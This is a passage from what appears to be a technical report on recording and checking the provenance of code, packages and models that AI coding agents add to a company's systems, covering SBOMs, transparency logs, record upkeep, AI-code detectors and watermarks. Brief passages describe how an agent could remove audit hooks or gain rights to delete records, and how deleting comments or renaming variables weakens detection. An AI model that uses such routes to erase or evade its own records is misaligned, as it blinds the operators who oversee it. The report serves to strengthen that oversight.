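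3. Search the agent records for everything else. These include process logs, the package proxy's log, signed session evidence and cloud logs that identify the agent. If none match, look for a record of a person making the change.
4. Label whatever remains as unattributed, and note which records the search covered.

Suppose the company finds eight components in its sales-report service:

| Component | Approved for this service? | Record of origin | Class |
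|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | Yes | Ben chose it | Human-configured |
| web-kit 4.2, a web framework | Yes | Ada named it in a ticket | Human-configured |
| sales.py | Yes | Signed evidence links it to session b7c8 | Agent-introduced |
| A translation model | Yes | Session b7c8 chose and downloaded it | Agent-introduced |
| settings.toml | An older version | Session a1b2's log contains the new digest | Agent-introduced |
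| text-tools 2.1 | No | The proxy delivered it to session a1b2, whose agent chose it | Agent-introduced |
| topics.gguf, a model file | No | None | Unattributed |
| A plugin in the reports database | No | The database log shows only the service's own account | Unattributed |

The digest matters because a tool that compared only file names would have treated the settings file as approved, even though the agent had changed a timeout in it on Tuesday.

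Digests are harder to use for text-tools because the proxy hashed the package archive but the container has the unpacked files, so the digests differ. An engineer can unpack the proxy's saved copy and compare the files one by one. If core.py is different, someone or something edited it after the install, and the edit needs its own record.

The company knows very little about topics.gguf. The proxy has no record of the download, and the file belongs to an account that both people and agents use.

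The plugin is 40 lines of code in a database row that the service loads at startup, so file and process scans don't list it separately. The company finds it only because an engineer exports the table and hashes each row. If the same code later appears in a session log, the company can reclassify the plugin as agent-introduced.

Sorting the service's components by the declaration alone would have produced one group of four approved components and another of the remaining four. Each group would have included two of the agents' components, so neither would have been a good starting point for a recall.

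### Blind spots

Runtime inventories most often miss interpreted code. A process list may show only "python3" for a service that loads hundreds of modules. Python's audit hooks can report modules as a program imports them, but the operator has to set up the hooks before the service starts. The hooks also slow the service slightly, and an agent that can edit the service's startup files may remove them.

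Code can also exist only in memory. An agent might send a short script to Python without saving it, so there is no file to hash. The session log may contain the script's text if the harness captured the whole command. Scanning memory is less helpful, because many ordinary programs generate code as they run, and the bytes of that code can change from one run to the next.

Operators can't scan the servers of outside services, so when an agent adds an automation to a hosted chat service, they can list it only if the provider offers a way to export it. CISA notes that hosted software changes so often that SBOMs for every version could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. The plugins found at OpenAI, covered in a later section, are another reason to include plugins in an inventory.

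Periodic scans often miss short-lived containers. If a container runs for 40 seconds at a random time and the scanner takes a snapshot every hour, the chance of catching it is 40/3,600, or about 1.1%. If an agent starts 50 such containers at independent times, the scanner still has a 57% chance of missing them all. Scanning every minute would raise the chance of catching each one to about 67%. A log of every container start is more reliable and doesn't require constant scanning.

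### How much SBOM tools miss

Published tests show that common SBOM tools miss many components, even in software that isn't changing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on JavaScript and Rust projects, using the projects' lockfiles as a reference. The tools' dependency lists differed substantially. They differed more when a project had no lockfile, and some SBOMs were empty. None of the tools ever filled in the mandatory supplier field.

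This is a particular problem when agents install packages, because `pip install` doesn't update a lockfile. A tool that reads only project files would miss text-tools in Ada's container, but one that scans installed packages could find it.

*Software Dark Matter* (2026) describes a study by Kawaguchi and colleagues of more than 3,500 public container images. The study found at least one manually installed package in 51% of the images, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installs. The tools also failed to identify 22.7% of the packages that ran. Agents' direct downloads probably resemble these manual installs, although the study didn't measure agents.

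Tools can also report the wrong version of a package they find. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested SBOM tools against a carefully checked set of Python projects. GitHub's tool was correct on 66.6% of package versions, and most of the others did much worse. A wrong version could cause a recall to miss an affected service.

Other accuracy figures may be too optimistic. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) points out that studies often count only the components that package managers list. These studies wouldn't penalise a tool for missing a library that an agent had copied directly into the project.

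The tests don't support relying on CISA's statement that tools have improved enough since 2021 that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate." Relying on it is especially hard to justify for components that someone added outside a package manager, so if text-tools isn't in an SBOM, an engineer should still search the proxy's log and the running containers. The operator should also use the same tool and version for both lists, because a switch from Syft to Trivy could look like drift when nothing has changed.

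*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes having AI agents maintain the inventory as the software runs, and reports that this captured runtime dependencies better than established provenance systems did. An operator who tries this should keep those agents separate from the ones making changes, so that no agent is the only source of information about its own work.

### What EU and US rules require

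The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have SBOMs for the products with digital elements that they sell in the EU. According to Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, the act came into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027. The security company Anchore notes that duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents have applied since 11 September 2026.

*Software bill of materials (SBOM)* quotes the act as requiring an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the SBOM, but must give it to market surveillance authorities if they make a reasoned request. If an agent adds text-tools directly to a product, the manufacturer has to list text-tools but doesn't have to list the packages it depends on. The clause doesn't require the manufacturer to record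 who or what chose a component.

*Mind the Gap* warns that faulty SBOM tools could lead manufacturers to break the rules unknowingly. The European Commission can specify the SBOM format and contents in more detail, and could settle some of the questions on which tools disagree.

The act covers products, so it probably doesn't apply to a service that Ada's company runs only for itself. The European Commission (2023) said in slides that the proposed act excluded services such as hosted software, which a separate law covers, but included remote processing that a product depends on.

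US guidance is broader but voluntary. CISA asks for every component, including indirect dependencies, and a new SBOM for each version or update. It also asks SBOM authors to state when they don't know something or are withholding it. This would cover text-tools and the packages it needs, but none of the 17 fields records whether an agent introduced a component.

TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that a White House budget office memo of 23 January 2026 lets federal agencies write contracts that require a current SBOM on request, but doesn't oblige them to do so. For cloud platforms, agencies that use these terms should ask for an SBOM of the live production environment. That SBOM could include packages that agents added after the build. A customer who wants to know which packages those were would have to ask for that separately and agree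 with the supplier on a field to record it.

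## Keeping provenance records accurate over time

Suppose the company has classified all eight components of its sales-report service and stored the results with its SBOM. The record is accurate when an engineer finishes it. Even if nobody tampers with it, parts of it will be wrong a year later, because the components will have changed, along with the logs, keys and people the record refers to.

### How a correct record goes wrong

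| What happens | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Ada copies a function from sales.py into another repository | The copy has no link to the session that wrote it |
| A colleague splits sales.py into two files | The record lists a path that no longer exists |
| The company rebuilds its base image | The new image has a new digest, which nobody has approved |
| Someone moves the tag "latest" to another image | A record filed under the tag now describes the wrong image |
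| The logging service deletes old logs | The record links to a missing transcript |
| The company replaces its signing key | Tools that know only the new key reject old signatures |
| Ada leaves the company | Nobody reads the address in the owner field |
| A second agent rewrites the first agent's code | The record lists only the first session |

Ordinary use of version control causes many of these losses, as the squash merge did in the ten-line example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that copying and cherry-picking (applying a single commit to another branch) can also detach a trailer from its code.

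Code also changes quickly. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed the lines that merged pull requests added to 215 open-source repositories, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. By the end of the year, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of humans' lines, with each pull request counted equally.

People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. Agents made the other 254, and in at least 228 of those the agent changed code written by the same product, such as Copilot editing Copilot's lines. Agents seldom edited other products' code in 2025, though this may have become more common as agents have taken on more of the coding. Even within one product, the original code and the edit usually come from different sessions, so a recall needs records of both.

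### How fast labels disappear

Small losses of provenance labels add up as components change. If each change has a 95% chance of preserving a component's label, the label has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving five changes and about a 60% chance of surviving ten. To keep 95% of labels through five changes, each change has to preserve about 99% of them.

This calculation assumes that labels are lost independently, but they are often lost in batches. One merge button that drops trailers can remove every label in a release. An operator should therefore measure the survival rate with a test repository whose labels are known. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests testing rebases, cherry-picks, squash merges, file moves, copied patches and partial adoption of an agent's work.

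Labels that are preserved can also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests that their dataset attributed to agents. An agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, but 6.2% were human work. They also estimated that 5.5% of the pull requests labelled human had visible evidence that an AI tool had written the code or the description.

### Rules for carrying labels forward

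Five rules prevent most of the avoidable errors:

1. Attach each record to a digest or commit ID, never to a name alone. New content needs a new record, even under an old name.
2. A derived file inherits the origin of everything whose content ends up in it.
3. Add to the history and never overwrite it. If a second agent edits the file, list both sessions.
4. A human review changes the approval field but not the authorship field.
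5. If the label is missing, the component is unattributed.

A file with several sources is agent-introduced if any part of it is. If no part is agent-introduced but some part is unattributed, the file is unattributed. The file is human-configured only if there is a record of a person choosing or writing every part.

Under these rules, more and more files will be labeled agent-introduced, until the label is no longer informative. It helps to record the share of each file that agents wrote, and to remove the label once none of an agent's content is left. But removal requires a reliable way to follow each line, which line numbers don't provide. Rahman and colleagues compared several methods on 299 lines that one of them had checked by hand. When a method that followed lines by identity, through moves and renames, reported a modification, it was right 98.7% of the time. A method that checked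 whatever was at the line's original number was right only 35.9% of the time, because an insertion higher up moves everything below it.

Review rules matter most when someone takes over another contributor's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a maintainer who submits someone else's fix in a new pull request, keeps the original commits and author, and becomes responsible for the decision to merge it. The same arrangement works when a maintainer adopts an agent's fix.

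*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person who directs the work as its author, regardless of how much an agent wrote. This makes sense for accountability, because the project's quality rules require someone other than the originator to verify the work. But if the record has only that author field, nobody can use it to find the code that a faulty model wrote, so an organisation with this policy needs a separate field for the agent.

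The rule about missing labels is needed because labels are often absent for no good reason. *Agent or Human?* cites an earlier finding that 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled human contained explicit agent identifiers. If the operator in the calculation above treated missing labels as human, 226 agent-introduced components would be classed as human-configured, and a recall would skip them. Research projects face the same choice. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) links commits to the parts of agent sessions that produced them, and leaves a part unlabelled when the evidence is ambiguous. This loses some data but avoids crediting the wrong session.

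### Generated code and merged files

Generated code is a good test of the inheritance rule. Suppose Ada writes a schema describing the tables in the sales database, and a generator turns it into 2,000 lines of Python. If Ada also chose the generator, the output is human-configured, even if an agent ran the command. If an agent later adds a single column to the schema, the whole next version of the file is agent-introduced, because the column could affect code anywhere in the file.

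A generated file's record should list the generator as a tool, with its version, and the generator should be classed separately from the file. If the generator's class also applied to its output, every program that a company built with a compiler that an agent chose would be classed as agent-introduced. An engineer who learns of a fault in the generator can search the tool field to find the files it produced.

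Merged files are harder. Suppose Ada wrote 60 lines of a file on one branch and an agent wrote 40 on another. If the branches don't conflict, git combines them and keeps the history of each line. The merged file is agent-introduced, with Ada as a second author. If both branches changed the same line, someone has to resolve the conflict:

- If Ben keeps the agent's version, the agent is still the author and Ben is the approver.
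- If Ben writes a new line, he is its author.
- If another agent resolves the conflict, its session joins the record.

If a contractor's branch with no records is merged too, the file is still agent-introduced, but the contractor's lines are unattributed.

No rule can separate an agent's edits from a developer's if they were mixed before anyone saved them separately. One developer interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), which presents a tool for AI-assisted programming, was annoyed that generated code got mixed with uncommitted work and was hard to separate later. A harness can prevent this by saving a snapshot of the files before the agent's first edit.

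### How a transparency log works

Even careful rules are of little use if someone can secretly edit the records. A transparency log, such as Sigstore's Rekor, is a list that its owner can extend but can't otherwise change without leaving evidence. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define the structure for logs of website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and note that it could hold any kind of data.

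Suppose the company's log has seven entries, each the digest of a signed statement. The log hashes every entry to get A to G, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree:

```
                root
              /      \
          ABCD        EFG
         /    \      /   \
       AB      CD   EF    G
      /  \    /  \  / \
     A    B  C   D E   F
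```

The leaf A is the hash of a zero byte followed by the first entry, and B is the same for the second entry. AB is the hash of a byte with the value one, followed by A and B. The different starting bytes stop anyone from passing off an inner value as an entry. The log signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a checkpoint.

**Inclusion proof.** To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the log's server supplies three hashes: C, AB and EFG. The checker then does the following:

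1. Hash the entry to get D.
2. Hash C and D together to get CD.
3. Hash AB and CD together to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD and EFG together, and compare the result with the signed root.

If someone had altered the entry, D would be different and the result wouldn't match. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A plain chain of digests, like the one in Soei, can also reveal changes, but the work of checking it grows in proportion to its length. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a log of agents' actions, uses a tree for that reason.

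A **consistency proof** shows that a new version of the log still contains everything in the old one. When the log had three entries, its root was the hash of AB and C. To let a checker compare that version with the current one, the server supplies AB, C, D and EFG. The checker combines AB and C to get the old root. It then builds CD from C and D, ABCD from AB and CD, and the new root from ABCD and EFG. If both roots match the signed checkpoints, the first three entries haven't changed. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

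**Witnesses.** A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees and show one to Ada and the other to an auditor. Both would receive valid proofs. Independent witnesses make this much harder. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and then adds a timestamped signature, called a cosignature. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, notes that one cosignature shows only that this witness hasn't seen a conflicting history. The specification *tlog cosignature* therefore lets users require signatures from several witnesses. If a user requires signatures from three of four witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints could both pass only if at least two witnesses signed both.

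A company may not want to publish its entries. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft proposal to the IETF, lets the company keep its log private and send only checkpoints to outside witnesses. The company declares the longest interval it will allow between checkpoints, so a missing one is noticeable. The interval also limits backdating. If checkpoints are an hour apart, someone could backdate an entry by about an hour, plus any delay at the witness, but not by a month. A witness the company runs itself doesn't count as independent.

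### False entries and missing events

A transparency log can reveal that someone changed, reordered or removed an entry after a witness signed the checkpoint. Like a signature, it can't show that the entry was true. Mih notes that witnesses can't show whether a company added every record it created, or whether it keeps another log elsewhere.

An operator can reduce the risk of missing log entries by having the deployment gate refuse any artifact without an inclusion proof. The operator still has to compare the log with process records and the live system to find changes that bypass the gate, such as new accounts.

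Someone also has to check the log. Laurie and colleagues explain that certificate logs don't detect bad certificates themselves and depend on domain owners to look for them. Similarly, the company should search for entries that are signed with its own identities but match no known session, since these could mean that someone has stolen a key.

Public logs also change. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the new version would periodically replace its log instances, each with its own address, and would not store attestations. It advises users to keep attestations and inclusion proofs with their artifacts. A later update, *rekor evolution*, says Sigstore will keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future, partly because moving to quantum-resistant cryptography will require disruptive changes anyway. An operator who expects to check a signature in ten years should save the proof,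 the checkpoint and the log's public key now.

### Blockchain anchoring

Another option is to put the digests on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, reported a small deployment. For each change by a coding assistant, the software does the following:

1. It writes the prompt, the code change and the time in a standard form and computes a digest.
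2. It uploads the full record to IPFS, a public file-sharing network.
3. It sends the digest and the file's address to a program on the blockchain, which stores them under the next number in sequence.

Once a record is anchored to a blockchain, anyone can check that it existed by a certain time, which key submitted it, and whether someone has altered or deleted it since. But whoever runs the system can invent a prompt or a code change before the software commits it to the blockchain, and the false record will pass the same checks as a true one. Santos recommends signing the data where the software captures it, as a session collector outside the agent's reach does. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists other problems that anchoring doesn't solve, such as an executed action that differs from the one a person approved.

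Santos's evidence is limited to 14 records on a test network and 50 artificial ones on a simulator. Estimated fees on a real network are $17.90–34.80 per 10,000 records, or 8–16 cents if the software anchored 100 at a time. These estimates exclude storage and depend on network prices. At the test network's price, the last test record would have cost about 30 cents, roughly 100 times the per-record estimate without batching, though test prices aren't representative of real ones.

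Blockchain anchoring avoids the need to find witnesses, but for most operators that isn't worth the extra cost and complexity. Santos recommends Rekor or OpenTimestamps, a free service that anchors digests in Bitcoin, to anyone who only needs timestamps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes periodic anchoring for agents' logs, notes that the EU AI Act's rule on event recording for high-risk systems doesn't require a blockchain.

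### Routine upkeep

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete or rewrite backups, or shorten how long the operator keeps them. The same restriction suits provenance records. An agent that can't delete records directly may still be able to take on an administrator role, edit an access policy or ask another service to delete them. The operator can test the restriction by trying to delete a dummy record with the agent's credentials, and should repeat the test whenever roles or permissions change.

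Logs usually expire a fixed time after they are created, which doesn't suit components that last for years. If an agent writes a script in March and the script downloads a model in August, a 90-day limit will have deleted the log of the agent's session before the model arrives. The countdown to deletion should start only when the component and everything derived from it are no longer in use.

Full transcripts are expensive to keep that long. Before deleting one, the operator should save the exact prompt and tool call that led to each surviving component. An AI-written summary is a poor substitute. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* reports that such summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decisions.

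In Mih's proposal, the old key signs a log entry that names its replacement, so a checker can follow the change. The operator also has to keep old public keys and the dates when they were valid. If someone steals a key, signatures made after the theft need other evidence before anyone relies on them. When Ada leaves, her name should stay in the history, but each of her components needs a new owner who can change or remove it.

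**Comparison and expiry.** The company should repeat the comparison from the previous section on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and after every incident. Approvals should expire. If Ben approved a model for internal summaries in 2026, someone should confirm in 2027 that the service still needs it and uses it only for internal summaries. Expiry should trigger a review rather than shut the component down, and it doesn't change the record of who introduced the component. Staggering the expiry dates helps, because a reviewer with 400 approvals due on the same day will probably renew them without checking.

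Replacing a server or container with a new one built from declared sources removes many undeclared components and gives the rest new records. Each label then comes directly from the source instead of being carried through a long series of changes. The sources need pinned versions, or the rebuild may bring in components that nobody has reviewed. A rebuild doesn't affect attached disks, databases, cloud accounts or outside services, so it wouldn't remove the plugin in the reports database. Before rebuilding, the operator should save a copy of the old system, because unexplained files, like the leftover material at OpenAI covered in a later section, may be evidence.

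### Measuring record quality

An operator can track a few numbers to see whether the records are getting better or worse:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Unattributed share | Unattributed components divided by all components found |
| Age of the oldest unattributed component | Time since it first appeared in an inventory |
| Label survival | Share of test labels still correct after a set of merges, copies and rebuilds |
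| Label accuracy | Share of labels in a random sample that an engineer can confirm |
| Evidence at risk | Share of live components whose logs will expire while they are still in use |
| Overdue approvals | Number of approvals past their expiry date |
| Recall time | Time needed to list everything from one randomly chosen harness release |

In the sales-report service, agents introduced at least four of the eight components, and two (25%) are unattributed, so the agents' share is between 50% and 75%. Reporting this range is better than guessing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives only a minimum of 14.5% for the visibly marked agent work in one project, because a follow-up study couldn't estimate the rest.

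The unattributed share can mislead on its own, because it rises when a better scanner finds plugins that were always there and falls when someone guesses at labels. Checking a random sample of the labels for accuracy guards against such guessing. Rahman and colleagues chose a sample of 325 to get a margin of error of five percentage points.

Large generated files can also distort the numbers. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally and included third-party and generated code, the share of human lines modified rose from 30.1% to 50.3%. Most of the added lines were in one bundled file. An operator should report code, packages, models and accounts separately, and leave generated files out of line counts.

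### Storage and privacy

Transcripts take up almost all of the storage. At 40 sessions a day and 5 MB per transcript, a company would add about 73 GB a year. A one-kilobyte record for each session, with digests and identifiers but no content, would add about 15 MB a year, which is small enough to keep for decades.

Privacy is a bigger constraint, because prompts and code changes can contain personal data. Santos warns that files on public IPFS are effectively impossible to erase, which conflicts with the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Mih's private log lets a company delete the content and keep only its digest. But a digest of something short, such as an email address, isn't anonymous, since anyone can hash likely addresses and look for a match. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to the content before hashing it, then delete that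 value when it deletes the content.

Signing can also expose personal data. If Ada signs through Sigstore's public service with her email address, the address goes into a permanent public log. A company can avoid this by signing with a service identity and keeping the link to Ada in its own records.

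## Inferring origin from the code itself

Even careful upkeep can't help with a component that never had a record, such as the 40-line plugin in the reports database. An engineer who has run out of logs can still examine the code. It may have habits typical of model-written code, or it may contain a watermark, a hidden signal that a model's provider added on purpose. (For topics.gguf, the unattributed model file, the lineage tests described earlier are the closest equivalent.)

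### How classifiers work

A classifier for AI-written code takes a file, function or commit and returns a score. Its developers train it on labelled examples and choose the score above which it flags code.

The simplest classifiers measure style, such as the length of names and lines or the number of comments. Some also parse the code into a syntax tree, which shows how its statements fit inside one another, and count the loops, branches and levels of nesting. Neural detectors don't need a list of features. Their developers take a model already trained on a large amount of code, such as CodeBERT, and train it further on the labelled examples.

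Other detectors use a language model to calculate how likely each token was, given the tokens before it. Models tend to generate likely tokens, so the first detectors of this kind classified predictable code as probably AI-written. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) tested six such methods, whose average AUC ranged from 0.475 to 0.518. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI example above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

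Much human code is predictable too, and Xu and colleagues correct for this with two copies of a small code model. They train one copy further on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. Each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the AI copy's probability to the human copy's. If the AI copy gives a variable name a probability of 0.30 and the human copy gives it 0.20, the score is ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. A closing bracket that gets a probability of 0.99 from both copies scores zero. The file's score is the average over its tokens.

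Reliable labels for training a detector are hard to get. Xu and colleagues had one model describe a human-written file and another write a new file from the description alone, so that the detector wouldn't simply learn to recognise rewrites. *Agent or Human?* used real commits instead, taking the AI labels from bot accounts and co-author trailers and then removing those marks before training.

### New languages, new models and edited code

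*Droid* (2025) found that most existing detectors struggled with code that a model had refined and were almost useless on code from models trained to imitate human code. Tests from 2026 use newer models and larger datasets, but detectors still struggle with edited code.

Detectors also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of code. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million examples from 77 models in nine languages. In one test, detectors they trained on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++ averaged a macro F1 of 0.63 on more puzzles in the same languages, 0.42 on puzzles in new languages, and 0.20 on research code and general software in the familiar languages. Macro F1 combines missed files and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On the whole test set, random guessing scored 0.46, higher than any detector they had trained. Some human-written samples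 fooled every detector, but no AI-written sample did, so the main problem seems to be that human code is more varied than the training examples.

Xu and colleagues had more success with new models. They trained their detector on output from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and two other models, then tested it on four models it hadn't seen. The table shows the share of AI-written files it detected at a threshold where it wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written files.

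| How AI was involved | Files caught |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar model wrote the whole file from a description | 90% |
| A model read a human-written file and wrote its own version | 89% |
| A model refactored parts of a human-written file | 51% |
| A model finished a file that a person had started | 26% |
| A model filled gaps in a human-written file | 13% |

The last three rows are closest to everyday agent work, since agents mostly change existing files. Long stretches of human code dilute the average, and a model filling a gap tends to copy the names and layout around it. Scoring blocks of eight lines raised the last two figures to 49% and 28%, but also raised false alarms to about 8%.

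Deleting comments weakens detection more than changing the formatting does. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human files, the detector caught 47% of AI-involved files on average, but only 21% once comments were deleted. Removing all formatting lowered the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.802.

At the strict threshold, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.55% to 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, depending on its version. One version had a false alarm rate of 4.3% on Dart, a less common language. The false alarm rate for individual lines was 17%, so an engineer shouldn't treat a highlighted line as evidence that a model wrote it.

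### Real commits with the marks removed

*Agent or Human?* is the most realistic of these tests, because agents made the commits during ordinary work. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, but most of its success came from the commit messages. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. The code changes alone gave an AUC of 0.716, which fell to 0.533 when the test compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month.

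This is a problem for the plugin in the reports database, which has no commit message. Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't solve it. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, with 16 labelled examples in its prompt, got an AUC of 0.802 from messages and code together, about the same as a conventional classifier.

Detectors also did worse on agents they hadn't trained on. Without Claude Code in the training data, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.524. A simpler detector, relying mainly on message length and the size of the change, still reached 0.702, but its threshold was so badly placed that it detected only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

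Results also changed over time. One detector, trained in June 2025 and never updated, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a drop in the share of Copilot's commits that contained a standard message template. People's commit messages have also grown longer since language models became available, which makes them harder to distinguish from agents' messages.

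### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of agent-written files and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. How far an engineer can trust its flags depends on how many of the files agents wrote. For 1,000 files, the results are:

| | Agents wrote 5% | Agents wrote 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written files that it flags | 45 of 50 | 675 of 750 |
| Human-written files that it flags | 95 of 950 | 25 of 250 |
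| Share of flags that are right | 45 of 140, or 32% | 675 of 700, or 96% |
| Agent-written share of the files it calls human | 5 of 860, or 0.6% | 75 of 300, or 25% |

If agents wrote little of the code, about two in three of the files that the detector flags as agent-written are actually human-written. If agents wrote most of the code, nearly every flag is right, but a quarter of the files that the detector labels human-written are agent-written. An engineer who skipped those files in a recall would miss 75 of the 750 agent-written files.

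*Agent or Human?* provides a real example of the first problem. Agents made 5.9% of the commits in its main test, and only 33% of the best detector's flags were right. The paper also shows that a flag is more likely to be right when agents make more of the commits, even if the detector hasn't improved. With a detector not updated since June 2025, the share of correct flags for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32% as Claude Code's share of commits rose from 0.3% to 10.8%.

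A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more agent code. At the strict setting, Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 47% of AI-involved files and 1% of human ones. If AI was involved in 5% of a company's files, about 71% of the flags would be correct. If it was involved in 75%, about 62% of the unflagged files would contain AI code.

### Estimating the share across many repositories

Errors that make a detector unreliable for one file matter less when the goal is to estimate the AI share of a large collection. If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the total:

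estimated AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the detector in the example flags 34% of the functions in a large set of repositories. The estimated share of AI-written functions is then (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%, but an engineer can't tell from this estimate which functions are AI-written.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used this correction in analysing more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US by the end of 2024. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* gives a figure of about 5% for 2022.

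To train the classifier, Daniotti and colleagues collected 4,000 human-written functions, including a sample from 2018, before capable code models existed. They had OpenAI models write matching functions from descriptions. The classifier had an AUC of 0.964 on test functions made in the same way. Its estimate of the share of AI-written code in the US in 2020 was about zero, which suggests the false-alarm rate was about right for code from that time.

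There is no equally simple check for later years, and outdated error rates can substantially skew the correction. In the example, if newer models had reduced the catch rate from 90% to 70%, the true share would be 40%, not 30%. If people's style had changed and the false-alarm rate had risen to 15%, the true share would be about 25%. Analysing more repositories wouldn't fix either error. The data also end in 2024, before coding agents were common, and the 29% includes code people pasted from chat windows or accepted from editor suggestions.

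Later work shows how misleading detector counts can be. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share of code they flagged in active repositories was falling, although most other evidence points to rising AI use in those years. The detectors may have been missing more of the newer models' code, but nobody can tell without true labels, and the study calls its results a proxy.

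Counting visible marks avoids this uncertainty but gives only a minimum count. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found that any single search method missed much of the agents' work. A broad search for "codex", the name of OpenAI's agent, also returned unrelated commits, while a stricter search found only 843 commits in one snapshot.

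*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a rate of detected AI use between 16.72% and 16.83% for the second quarter of 2026. The range is narrow because it accounts only for ambiguous branch names. Undisclosed AI use could make the true rate much higher.

### How a watermark works

With a watermark, the detector looks for a signal that the provider chose in advance, so the false-alarm rate can be much lower. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, describe a scheme called KGW that adds one while the model is writing:

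1. Before each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. It raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model chooses them more often.
3. The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.
4. It calculates how far the count is above what chance would produce.

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each token, and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Ordinary text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. The z-score is therefore 30/7.1, or 4.2, and about one in 90,000 ordinary texts would score that high.

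Code offers fewer free choices than prose. A writer can often replace "big" with "large", but after `import numpy as`, almost every programmer writes `np`. *RoCoMark* (2026) notes that changing a single token can stop a program from compiling or change what it does. If 40 of the 200 tokens were free choices and the same 65% of those were green, the z-score would be only 1.9, and about 3% of unmarked code would score as high. The SWEET scheme therefore changes only the choices where the model has several plausible options, and STONE leaves syntax unchanged. Only someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can use these schemes.

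### PromptMark

PromptMark, a watermarking method that Fahad and colleagues published in June 2026, works with commercial models because it needs only a prompt. It uses the 10 to 12 letters that most often begin names in human-written Python, and a secret key determines which of them are green. The prompt tells the model to start variable names, other safe identifiers and comments with green letters. If the code fails its tests or the signal is too weak, the software sends feedback and the model tries again, usually no more than once or twice.

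The detector counts the names whose first letter is green and calculates a p-value, the probability of finding at least that many by chance. Suppose 55% of names in ordinary code start with a green letter. If 17 of a file's 20 names do, the p-value is about 0.005. If Ada renames four variables and only 13 names still start with a green letter, the p-value rises to 0.25 and the watermark is no longer detectable.

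Fahad and colleagues tested the final version on two sets of short programming tasks. AUC was 0.994 and 0.970 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.987 and 0.930 for Claude Sonnet 4. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught between 64% and 97% of the watermarked programs. The lowest figure was for Claude on HumanEval, where solutions tend to contain fewer names and comments. A 40-line plugin also has few names and comments, which makes its watermark harder to detect.

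If several models share a key, the watermark can identify only the key holder. Giving each model its own key lets the detector identify the model, but the watermark still doesn't show which session wrote the code or who asked for it.

### Renaming, formatting and rewriting

Ordinary maintenance can weaken a watermark even if nobody is trying to remove it. In one test of PromptMark, deleting comments reduced the AUC from 0.983 to 0.946. When Fahad and colleagues had another model paraphrase the code and rename variables, the AUC fell to 0.714. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin et al., 2025) reports that removing comments also significantly weakened earlier watermarks.

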